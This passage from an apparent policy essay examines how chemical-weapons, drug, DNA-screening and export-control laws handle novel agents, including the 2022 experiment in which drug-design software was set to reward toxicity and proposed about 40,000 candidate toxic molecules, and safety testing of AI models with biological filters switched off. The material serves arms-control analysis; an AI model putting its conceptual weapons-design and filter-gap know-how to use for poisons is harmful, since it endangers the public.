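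The new test works particularly badly for unfamiliar poisons, because few people would associate a frog toxin with chemical warfare and nobody could associate a newly invented compound with it. A court could still consider the circumstances, and Roberts accepted that even Bond's chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone put them in a city's water supply. An assassination with an unlisted nerve agent would probably also count as use of a chemical weapon. But a person caught with an unfamiliar poison before using it would have a stronger defense under this test than under the treaty's definition.

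Courts also need a minimum threshold for severity. The treaty omits one for good reason, because a government could develop weapons that fall just below it. But a law that applies to everyone will also apply to quarrels between neighbours. Legislators could keep the broad definition and reserve the heaviest penalties for serious injury or danger to many people, much as some AI laws measure harm by deaths or financial losses. They could also have cases screened before trial. In England and Wales, a chemical weapons prosecution requires the Attorney General's consent, though this makes defendants depend on an official's judgment.

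The test of intent also needs adapting. The treaty's version suits governments, which can reasonably be asked to explain a large stock of poison. For individuals, it puts spite and pranks in the same category as terrorism. Bond clearly meant to hurt her friend, so a law requiring intent to harm would still have covered her, but one requiring intent to kill or seriously injure would not. Under the stricter law, though, prosecutors would struggle to convict someone who kept a large amount of a very toxic chemical and refused to say why. A sensible law might therefore require proof of serious intent for small amounts of common chemicals and make holders justify large or exceptionally toxic stocks.

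### The criterion in national law

*Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (Rietiker, 2014) treats Bond as a case about the duty to put the treaty into national law. Ordinary criminal law already covers much of the harm people do with chemicals, including murder with an unlisted poison. The general purpose criterion adds the most to ordinary law before anyone is hurt, because it lets police act against a person who possesses an unlisted poison for use as a weapon.

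Some countries have copied the criterion closely. India's implementing act requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the permitted purpose. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act does too, but it permits law enforcement only "within the State". This excludes police operations abroad, whereas the treaty leaves open whether the police exemption covers them.

It is not clear how many other countries have done the same. The OPCW's figures for the Middle East concern implementation of the treaty as a whole, so they do not show how many countries could prosecute someone for possessing a new poison.

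## AI systems that design new toxic molecules

The general purpose criterion covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. When governments negotiated the treaty, inventing one usually took a team of chemists and years of laboratory work. Software can now propose thousands of new toxic molecules, but most of the work of making a weapon comes afterward.

### An experiment with drug-design software

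Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to search for new medicines. It accepted an invitation to speak at a 2021 Swiss government conference on new technology and weapons treaties. The organisers wanted to know how someone might misuse drug-discovery software, which the company's researchers had never considered. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues ran an experiment to find out and published it in 2022.

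The main parts of drug-design software are a generator that proposes molecules and a scoring model that predicts how each one would behave in the body, including whether it would be poisonous. The scores guide what the generator proposes next. Drug developers set the software to penalise predicted toxicity, but someone looking for poisons could set it to reward toxicity instead. Better toxicity predictions therefore make medicines safer but also make the software more useful for designing poisons.

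In less than six hours, the company's software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that these included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances that might be toxic. The software predicted that many of the new substances would be more poisonous than VX. Urbina told the magazine that the work "just felt a little surreal" because it was so similar to what the company ordinarily did. The researchers withheld the details of their method and decided to restrict access to any models they released later.

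The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. The toxicity figures were predictions, and they did not study how someone would store a poison or deliver it to victims. Finding VX among the results is some evidence that the predictions were sound, because scientists already know how toxic VX is. It is weaker evidence about the new molecules, which nobody has tested.

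Even a good scoring model would include many false alarms in a list like this. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, cites toxicity models that averaged 87% accuracy across nine kinds of test. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time. Suppose that a model with 87% accuracy screens 100,000 new molecules, 100 of which are as poisonous as a nerve agent. It would correctly flag 87 of those, along with about 13,000 of the others, so fewer than one in 100 flagged molecules would be that poisonous. The proportion among the company's 40,000 could be much higher, since the software was steering towards toxic molecules, but nobody knows, and finding out would require making and testing them, which is slow and dangerous.

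The experiment is a bigger problem for the treaty's lists than for its ban. The 40,000 candidates outnumber the scheduled chemicals in the OPCW's handbook by about 18 to 1, and states are slow to change the Schedules. Some presumably belong to families that the Schedules already cover, but governments can't examine new molecules one at a time as fast as software can propose them. The ban's general purpose criterion covers all the candidates without amendment.

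### General-purpose models and protein design

The company's software was a specialist tool, but general-purpose models can now do some similar work. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. This matters for arms control because some poisons, including ricin, are proteins, and both the chemical and biological weapons treaties would cover a newly designed protein poison.

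In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind (attach) to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. Of the 322 candidates tested, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. Results also varied considerably between targets, and the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

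The models did better at redesigning parts of existing antibody fragments, where 128 of 182 new sequences bound to the target. This task is easier because the rest of the fragment already works.

A protein that binds to its target is not necessarily harmful. Many medicines work by binding to a protein, and a protein that binds may have no effect at all. As oaoage notes, later tests check whether a protein binds only to its target, remains stable, has a biological effect and is safe. A harmful protein would also have to enter the body intact, reach the right tissue and disrupt something vital at a low dose. OpenAI's experiment tested none of this, so its result is not evidence that GPT-6 can design a toxin.

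It also does not show that the models can design nerve agents, which are much smaller molecules than proteins. The most relevant result comes from a computer test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, on which GPT-6.2 scored 93% and a specialised program 50%. OpenAI acknowledged that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

More important for regulators, one model can now do work that used to require several specialised programs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an earlier OpenAI model after the company had switched off the model's filters for dangerous biological requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. A rule that restricted only specialised design software would therefore not cover models that can operate or rebuild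 it.

OpenAI also has a separate model for the life sciences and controls who may use it. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on trust-based access and on biological and chemical safeguards. The addendum lists medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities, but most of the tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical" concern biology. Chemical weapons may be getting less attention than biological ones, perhaps because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person.

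### Whether production is still the obstacle

Some specialists think AI is a distraction from more urgent problems. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that scenarios about AI and biological weapons get most of the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin in Ukraine. They argue that speculation about future threats has filled the gap left by cuts to American expertise on unconventional weapons. They want policymakers to rely more on data about how countries are developing and using these weapons now. Their complaint is about priorities, so it could be right even if AI makes weapons easier to design.

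There is also a technical case for scepticism, because ideas for poisons were never scarce. Anyone who wants to kill people with chemicals can already read about sarin and VX, so a longer list of candidates does not remove the main difficulty, which is making them. The OPCW's working group accepts that illicit production has historically required practical experience as well as ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. Much of that experience is tacit, meaning chemists learn it by doing the work and cannot easily write it down.

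Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, shows how hard it can be to produce and deliver a chemical weapon. The sect had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own sarin plant, but it used impure sarin and a crude method of release when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, though a skilled military programme could probably have killed far more. A new molecule would have been harder for the sect to make, because its chemists would have had no published work to follow.

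Poison is easier to deliver to one person than to a large number of people. The poison that killed Dawn Sturgess was in a perfume bottle. A state that wants to assassinate someone needs only a small amount, already has chemists and may want a poison that hospital laboratories do not recognise. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger for terrorists and lone attackers than for governments.

Automation may replace some of the skill that the sceptics say is missing. The working group describes two kinds of laboratory that could do this. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the experiment. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to decide which experiment to do next. A customer could in principle design a molecule and have it made without handling any chemicals, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases of ingredients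 would see only part of what was happening.

This is mostly a concern about the future. A RAND study that the working group cites identified only 15 organisations running cloud laboratories, and automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. Cloud laboratories may be easier to police than private ones because all the chemicals stay with the provider, which can check its customers, keep records and refuse an order. A government or criminal group that owned a self-driving laboratory would have no outside provider overseeing its work.

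For now, the difficulty of production probably still stops most individuals, and AI design tools alone do little to change that. It would be unwise to rely on this for long, because AI systems can also plan experiments and correct mistakes, which makes lack of skill the obstacle they are most likely to reduce.

### What the OPCW's working group recommends

The working group had 15 members from universities, industry, the military and the Scientific Advisory Board. It met during 2025 and made 16 recommendations in March 2026, many of them about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work.

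It found that there are "thousands of potential analogues" of known chemical weapons that may be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". These analogues are not listed in the Schedules, but the ban still covers them.

The group's discussion of misuse doesn't mention the general purpose criterion. Someone who read only that discussion might conclude that a poisoner could stay within the law by choosing an unlisted molecule. The group also suggests that software vendors block attempts to design "prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals", but the treaty allows every chemical for at least some purposes. Filters built from the Schedules would miss the new molecules that worry the group.

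The recommendations on monitoring are sensible but modest. The OPCW would keep following AI in general and formally monitor automated laboratories, partly through exercises that test what the laboratories can do. It would also maintain a current list of vendors whose software designs molecules or plans how to make them, paying particular attention to products that anyone can use without proving who they are. OPCW staff would explain the risks relevant to the treaty to these companies and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so vendors could ignore its advice.

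The group also wants a list of warning signs that would help national authorities recognise misuse. Its suggestions include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive requests, the rapid development of new precursors, and the acquisition or synthesis of toxic chemicals or new analogues "without legitimate context". The last sign is close to the general purpose criterion because it covers unlisted chemicals and depends on the reason for having them.

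Warning signs of this kind will be more useful for online services, where the vendor can see customers' queries, than for open-source models that people download and run on their own computers, where nobody else can see the queries. They will also cause false alarms, since drug companies develop new precursors quickly too and often have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

AI could help more with detection. OPCW inspectors identify a chemical mainly by comparing its spectrum with a library of known spectra. The library has no entry for a new poison. Models can now predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, so a laboratory could recognise a new agent the first time it appeared in a sample. This would address one weakness of routine inspections, although inspectors would still need a reason to look for unlisted chemicals and permission to do so.

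To prepare for this, the group recommends that the OPCW explore using AI to map the molecules around known chemical weapons and predict their properties. The treaty permits this because its purpose is protective. But the map would be a catalogue of possible weapons, and states were already nervous in 2018 about revealing which Novichok agents were most dangerous. The OPCW keeps confidential data on computers with no outside connection, and the map would need at least the same protection.

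### How the treaty applies to designs and models

The treaty's drafters were thinking of chemicals, shells and factories. Their definition of a chemical weapon applies easily to a new poison once someone has made it, but is harder to apply to the software that designed it.

| Object | Is it a chemical weapon? | How else the treaty might apply | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure on a screen | No, because it is not a chemical | As part of developing a weapon, or as help to someone who is | Where research ends and development begins |
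| One gram of the new chemical | Yes, unless the purpose is permitted and the type and quantity fit it | Reporting rules, if it is on a Schedule | Little, apart from how to prove the purpose |
| Model built to find toxic molecules | Almost certainly not | As part of a weapons programme, or as help to one | Whether software can count as "equipment" |
| General-purpose model | No | As help, if the developer knows what the user is doing | How much the developer must know or intend |

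A molecule that exists only as a computer design cannot poison anyone, so it does not meet the definition of a toxic chemical. But Article I forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons, and designing a molecule to make a weapon from it seems to be an early part of development. Lawyers disagree about how early development starts, because the treaty does not define the word and does not ban research as such. A state could say that it was only studying possible threats. The 2022 experiment is an easier case, since the researchers meant to warn people and made none of the molecules.

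Sharing a design can also break the treaty, because Article I forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The purpose test works for information much as it does for chemicals. Sending a molecule's structure to a laboratory that intends to make a weapon would be assistance, but sending it to one developing an antidote would not.

The condition about types and quantities doesn't transfer so well. An inspector who doubts that an army is testing gas masks can point to its 50 tonnes of phosgene. A computer file provides no similar evidence of quantity, because it is easy to copy and takes up almost no physical space. A defensive programme might have as much reason as an offensive one to study 40,000 molecules. Investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as messages, orders for ingredients or work on munitions.

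Once someone makes a gram of the chemical, the usual rules apply. If it belongs to a Schedule 1 family, the stricter limits on its use apply too, even though its maker might not realise that it belongs to one without comparing its structure with the family definitions.

A model built to find toxic molecules is harder to classify. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon includes equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment of" chemical munitions. Employment means using the munitions, so the clause fits a launcher or perhaps a program that controls a drone's spray nozzle. Whether software can be equipment is unsettled, but even if it can, the clause probably does not cover a molecule-design program, because such a program is used long before any munitions are. The treaty's rules on weapons factories also fit poorly, because they concern equipment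 through which chemicals flow.

The treaty's ban on development would still cover a government that used such a model in a weapons programme, and its ban on assistance would cover a government that supplied the model to someone else's programme. The treaty does not seem to ban the model itself, though. Britain's offence of making or adapting a model to create child abuse images shows what such a ban might look like. But abuse-image generators have almost no good uses, whereas drug companies need models that recognise toxic molecules, and the OPCW may soon want models that search for them. A similar offence for chemistry would therefore need a purpose test and clear protection for defensive work.

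National laws sometimes go further than the treaty. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to install or construct equipment intended for producing chemical weapons. This offence comes closer to covering design software than the treaty's clause on munitions does, although a court might decide that designing a molecule is not producing it. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be a crime to possess a document, including a computer file, that is likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defence, so a researcher with a list of toxic structures would need to be able to explain why they have it.

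The treaty's ban on assisting "in any way" is broad enough to include a chatbot's help, but a developer who releases a general-purpose model to millions of people does not usually know that a particular user is making a poison. The treaty does not specify what the person giving the help must know or intend. The general law on states that help each other break international law requires the helper to know the circumstances, and lawyers dispute whether the helper must also intend the result. On either view, ordinary release of a general-purpose model is probably not assistance. A company that learned what a customer was doing and continued to help would be in a much weaker position.

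The treaty binds companies only through national law, and the American statute applies only to people who act knowingly. A broad reading of "assistance" might also cover the publisher of a chemistry textbook that a poisoner had read, and it would conflict with Article XI, which protects the exchange of scientific and technical information for permitted purposes.

Article VI may be a better basis for regulating AI models. It requires each state to take the necessary measures to ensure that toxic chemicals are developed, made and used on its territory only for permitted purposes. A government could argue that this duty now includes requiring vendors of powerful design tools to check their customers, even if selling the tools is not itself a breach. Another could reply that policing laboratories and chemical sales is enough. Member states could settle the point without amending the treaty, as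 they did for aerosols in 2021, but if they decided by majority vote, the states that voted against the decision might again be unpersuaded.

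## Designer drugs, DNA orders and hacking tools

The general purpose criterion works in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because other states can ask a government to explain a stock of poison. Lawmakers in three other fields could not rely so heavily on purpose. Someone who sells a new recreational drug means people to take it, so lawmakers have to decide which drugs to ban. A company that makes DNA to order receives a sequence and a delivery address, and may know little about the customer's plans. Software that breaks into a computer works the same way whether a thief or the computer's owner runs it.

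### Banning drugs by name or by family

Designer drugs, which officials call new psychoactive substances, imitate illegal drugs but differ slightly so that sellers can claim they are legal. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 of them at the end of 2025, including 50 that first appeared in Europe that year, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). When a law bans one molecule, makers start selling a similar one. Governments fear a weapons chemist might make the same kind of substitution in secret. Because it has happened so often with drugs, drug law offers better evidence than arms control about how well different definitions work.

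Many drug laws start with a list of named substances, and that list is slow to change. In January 2026 the EU banned three synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, after scientists had assessed each one during 2025. Two of the three were already among four cathinones that together made up 44 tonnes of the new drugs that EU authorities seized or recorded as imports in 2024. HHC, a chemically altered relative of the active compound in cannabis, reached Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis. By the time it came under international control in December 2025, laboratories had found 40 compounds of this type on European markets, some of them replacements for HHC.

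The United States bans the relatives of the opioid fentanyl with a family definition. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) imposed the ban by temporary order in February 2018, and Congress made it permanent in July 2025. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) describes five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covers any substance that results from one or more of them. The Attorney General may publish a list of these substances, but absence from the list "does not negate the control status" of a substance. Such a list therefore helps people recognise banned drugs without limiting the ban, much as the Schedules do for chemical weapons.

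The fentanyl family includes thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) suggests that this is why the DEA did not make the ban on the whole family permanent through its own procedures. Critics seem right that the definition is both too broad, because it may include inactive substances, and too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl.

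An overly broad definition is a bigger problem here than it was for the Novichok families, because fentanyl is a medicine and some of its relatives might be useful too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study these substances after the 2018 order, but the researchers described delays and other difficulties. The 2025 Act lets many scientists start sooner. Those who already have a suitable registration can begin a qualifying project 30 days after notifying the government, and others must receive a response within 45 days. The Act has no fast way to remove a substance that turns out to be harmless, although several rival bills included one.

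It is hard to tell how well the family ban has worked. GAO found that police encountered fewer of the unlisted fentanyl relatives after the ban began, and law enforcement officials said it had reduced the incentive to make them, but GAO did not determine the cause. Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* records two people sentenced for trafficking the banned relatives in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020, with no separate figures after that. Sentences for trafficking fentanyl itself rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. There may have been so few sentences for the relatives because the ban deterred traffickers, or because traffickers had plenty of ordinary fentanyl and no longer needed the relatives.

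The main weakness of family bans, that drugs from another family can replace the banned ones, is clearer in Europe. EUDA credits controls in Europe and in source countries with reducing the number of new drugs that appear each year, especially fentanyl derivatives and synthetic cannabinoids (drugs that imitate cannabis). But since 2019 another family of opioids, the nitazenes, has largely replaced fentanyl derivatives on the European market. By the time China banned nitazenes as a family in July 2025, a third family, the orphines, had arrived. Five EU countries reported 18 deaths of people with confirmed exposure to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

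The number of new drugs can fall without harm falling, because the count depends partly on what laboratories look for and a few old substances can supply a large market. EU authorities reported a record 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances in 2024, with five substances making up almost 90% of it. Tonnage is also a rough guide to harm, since a small number of bulk shipments caused most of the increase, and a gram of a nitazene can do far more damage than a gram of a cathinone.

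### The "substantially similar" test

The United States already had a catch-all clause for drugs that its lists leave out. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 defines these drugs by structure, function and purpose. A substance's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest schedules. Prosecutors generally also have to show that it has a similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. The Act applies only if the seller intends people to consume the substance.

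*McFadden v. United States* (2015) shows how sellers responded. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Stephen McFadden supplied powders known as "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, which paid $15 a gram and charged customers between $30 and $70. He often labelled the powders "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. These labels were an attempt to escape the purpose part of the test, but they were hard to believe because he promoted the powders by comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth.

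A jury convicted McFadden on nine counts. The trial judge had told jurors that, to convict, they must find that McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. The Supreme Court held that the government must also prove that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors can do this by showing that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

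McFadden argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his stricter test of knowledge. The Court answered that the law was unambiguous, and that requiring knowledge makes vagueness less of a concern in any case. The knowledge requirement protects people who do not know what they are selling, but it does not specify how similar two molecules must be. Chief Justice Roberts argued in a separate opinion that a person can know exactly which drug he has without knowing its legal status. As an example, he asked readers which of two cough suppressants was a controlled substance.

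The test is also difficult to apply. Congressional Research Service (2024) reports the Justice Department's view that analogue cases are burdensome because they raise "complex chemical and scientific issues" about each substance. Some synthetic drugs may escape the test because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of more than one class of drugs. This helps explain why officials wanted a family ban on fentanyl's relatives even though the 1986 Act already covered many of them. With a family definition, prosecutors can prove a structure once and don't have to argue about similarity and effect in every trial.

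### Banning an effect

The UK chose a function-based definition. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it an offence to produce, supply, import or export for human consumption any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so changes a person's mental functioning or emotional state. That description fits wine and coffee, so the Act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

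The Act still contains a list, but of substances people may sell. This is easier to keep up to date than a list of banned drugs, because popular harmless substances appear much less often than designer drugs. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found no evidence that the law had harmed trade in the exempt products, and the government had not needed to change the exemptions.

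The definition also withstood challenges in court. The Court of Appeal rejected defendants' arguments that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine or was not psychoactive within the meaning of the Act. In cases about synthetic cannabinoids, defendants argued that laboratory testing could not show an effect on people, but Crown Court judges ruled that the drugs in question fell within the Act.

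The Act covers a new drug as soon as someone makes it for people to take, but a prosecutor may have to wait for scientific evidence. A forensic laboratory has to match the seized substance with a reference sample, and if nobody has tested that substance before, the police must decide whether to commission tests of its effects.

The law worked best against open sales. Within six months, police forces had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs, and another 31 specialist shops had closed. Many shops had stopped before the Act took effect. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. But street dealers became the main source for some users, synthetic cannabinoids remained common in prisons, and new substances kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had reasons to invent them, because the older drug law carries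 heavier penalties and the market is international.

Prosecution figures are weak evidence of whether the Act is working. The review counted about 270 prosecutions across the UK. For England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions for the offence of supplying or offering to supply* lists 56 supply charges in 2017, 26 in 2021 and 15 in the first half of 2022. These figures count charges that reached a first hearing, not people or convictions. Charges may have fallen because fewer people were selling the drugs, because police had other priorities, or because the government kept moving drugs from the 2016 Act to the older one. It moved a generation of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016 and 29 more drugs the following June, so ministers evidently still wanted a list for the drugs they considered most harmful.

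Deaths are an equally poor test of the definition. After the Act took effect, deaths linked to new psychoactive substances fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland, where the same Act applied. Reuters reported that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before. The 2016 definition had covered these opioids years before they became a serious problem in Britain. A better definition would be unlikely to have prevented the deaths, because the people supplying nitazenes were already breaking the law.

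### Matching DNA orders against listed pathogens

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the gene's sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Researchers do this routinely, for example to study diseases or develop vaccines. The same service could supply someone who wanted to make a toxin or a dangerous microbe.

Many DNA companies screen their orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of pathogens and toxins that governments regulate. If the two are similar enough, a specialist reviews the order, and the company may ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Like a definition that covers a whole family of chemicals, this screening can flag a close variant that nobody has recorded. It also causes false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, and it can miss sequences that AI has redesigned.

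American law defines the smallpox virus, variola, partly by a numerical threshold of genetic similarity. Since 2004, it has been a crime to make or possess variola without authority from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The penalty is 25 years to life in prison. The official text, published by GovInfo, covers any virus that "can cause human smallpox" and any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, with "more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of variola major or variola minor.

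The law's 85% threshold was imprecise because scientists had not agreed on how to interpret measurements of similarity between related viruses. By at least one method, several of variola's milder relatives might pass 85%, including vaccinia, the live virus used to make smallpox vaccine. On a broad reading, the law could have made criminals of vaccine manufacturers and even of doctors who gave the vaccine. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the law because it thought sequence similarity alone could not meaningfully define an agent.

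Health officials asked government lawyers what the law meant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that a "derivative" must be something people have made from variola major or its components. Natural relatives such as vaccinia and cowpox are therefore lawful whatever their percentage, even if scientists found that one of them had evolved from variola. The opinion did not decide how to calculate the percentage. The lawyers relied on the law's stated aim of controlling weapons with "no legitimate private use", and on the principle that courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

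The result is sensible, but it depends on where a virus came from, and the 85% figure matters only once that is settled. Two viruses with identical sequences could have a different legal status if one was natural and the other was engineered from variola. The part of the definition about causing human smallpox doesn't depend on origin, but no one could ethically infect people to test whether a new virus meets it, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence.

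### Screening DNA by function

Screening by function would flag a sequence for what it does, regardless of what it resembles. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) considered whether the United States could regulate dangerous organisms this way. Its main finding was that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would have the properties of a select agent (a pathogen or toxin the government regulates as a severe threat), and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. Whether an organism is dangerous depends on how its genes work together, how it interacts with its host, and whether it can survive and spread.

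Danger is easiest to predict from genes in the case of toxins. The Council's report notes that gaining a toxin gene may turn a relatively harmless bacterium into a potent threat. But the anthrax bacterium and the smallpox virus each have many genes that help them infect and kill, so identifying one gene reveals much less. Prediction has improved greatly since 2010, and AI models can now design working proteins. The report's finding is probably less accurate today for single proteins than for whole organisms.

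Function-based screening, as DNA companies and governments now use the term, is less ambitious than the prediction the Council considered. It checks orders against a database of sequences that researchers have already linked to disease or poisoning, and flags matches whether or not they come from a listed organism. It therefore covers more than a list of pathogens does, but it cannot detect a harmful function that nobody has studied. The database also needs protection, for the same reason as the OPCW's proposed map of possible chemical weapons.

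Governments have been slow to require any screening of DNA orders. In a 2024 framework, the White House instructed federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. It planned to extend screening in October 2026 to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unregulated organisms. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The UK published voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening.

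At the start of 2026, none of the three had a law in force that required every DNA company to screen its orders. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for the reviews and may lose impatient customers to competitors. A customer whose order is refused can also try another company.

### Export controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on a common list of weapons and sensitive civilian goods. Each state then requires export licences for listed items under its own law. In December 2013 the group added products connected with "intrusion software" to the list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

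The states defined intrusion software by its function. It is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the way a program normally runs so that the device follows outside instructions. The states controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself. Doing so would have made anyone who carried an infected laptop abroad an exporter.

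Security researchers objected that this described their own work. They often have to write code that exploits a flaw to prove it is real, and companies pay testers to break into their networks with tools much like the ones criminals use. The control on technical knowledge worried them most. If a researcher in one country found a flaw in a product from another, explaining it to the manufacturer might require an export licence. Published information was exempt, so publishing an unrepaired flaw could be legally safer than reporting it privately to the manufacturer.

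The dispute grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed to require licences for exports to every country except Canada. Companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and the government decided to renegotiate the control instead of adopting it. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was legally difficult to move information about flaws across borders.

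In December 2017 the Wassenaar states narrowed the control. People no longer need a licence to share technical knowledge if they are reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or responding to a cyberattack. The states also changed the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to the narrower "command and control", and exempted products that only deliver authorised updates. The exemption for reporting flaws depends on purpose, so a description of a flaw that needs no licence when sent to a manufacturer for repair may need one when sent to a spyware company. When the United States applied the control in 2022, it allowed many exports without a licence, but not if the exporter had reason to know that someone would use the product without the computer owner's permission.

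The 2017 changes removed much of the control's excess breadth, though sellers of testing tools still have to check whether they need a licence. The control has been less successful at restraining spyware, because it requires sellers to get permission and governments have often given it. Italy granted the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016. Israel, which follows the group's list but is not a member, licensed exports of Pegasus, phone spyware that some governments used against journalists. The definition covered these products and the authorities knew about the sales, so the failure lay in governments' decisions to license them.

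### Whether the terms still fit AI models

AI models can now find software flaws and write code that exploits them. The definition of intrusion software still fits that code, because it depends on what the code does rather than how it was written, but the other terms fit less well.

The control applies to products specially designed or modified to create or direct intrusion software. A general-purpose model can create such software, but the control probably does not cover the model because its developer built it to do many other things as well. The control might cover a model that someone had trained further for breaking into computers. This distinction made sense when ordinary software could not do the work of a specialised tool, but it makes little sense if a general-purpose model can do that work just as well.

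It is also unclear what counts as an export. The drafters had in mind a company that sends a product to a foreign customer. Someone who uses an AI service from abroad gets answers but no copy of the model, and American officials have generally not treated remote use of software as an export. An answer that explains how to exploit a flaw might count as an export of technical knowledge, but the company may not know that its model has given one. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the exemption for published software would probably free the model from the control.

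The exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks have held up better than the definition of which tools are controlled. If AI finds flaws faster, defenders will have more to report and less time to wait for a licence. The phrase "specially designed" no longer separates dangerous tools from the rest, so a revised control would probably have to describe a level of ability, as the cyber thresholds in some AI companies' safety policies do.

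### Coverage and over-breadth

| Rule | New things covered | Harmless things at risk | What protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on fentanyl's relatives | Every member of the family | Inactive substances and possible medicines | Permits for research |
| US "substantially similar" test | Drugs close enough in structure and effect | Few | Proof of knowledge and of intended consumption |
| UK ban on psychoactive substances | All that have the effect | Many everyday products | A list of exemptions |
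| Matching of DNA orders | Close relatives of listed pathogens and toxins | Ordinary genes that harmless microbes share | Review by a specialist |
| Function-based DNA screening | Any sequence with a known harmful function | Research on disease and toxins | Questions about the customer and the work |
| Wassenaar control | Products specially designed for intrusion software | Tools for testing and repairing systems | Exemptions for defensive work |

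The UK's drug law has the widest coverage in the table, yet it has caused surprisingly little trouble because its drafters could name almost every psychoactive product that people legitimately buy, and few honest businesses wanted to sell unknown ones. The Wassenaar states could not list every legitimate hacking tool, because attackers and defenders use the same techniques and defenders keep inventing new ones. They had to exempt activities instead of products, so the rule again depended on purpose.

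A rule can also be broader when its false alarms do less harm. When a DNA company stops a harmless order, the customer usually answers some questions and waits, but a scientist who misjudges the smallpox law faces at least 25 years in prison. A loose measure of similarity can therefore be acceptable for choosing which orders to review, but not for defining a crime.

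## Capability thresholds in AI company safety frameworks

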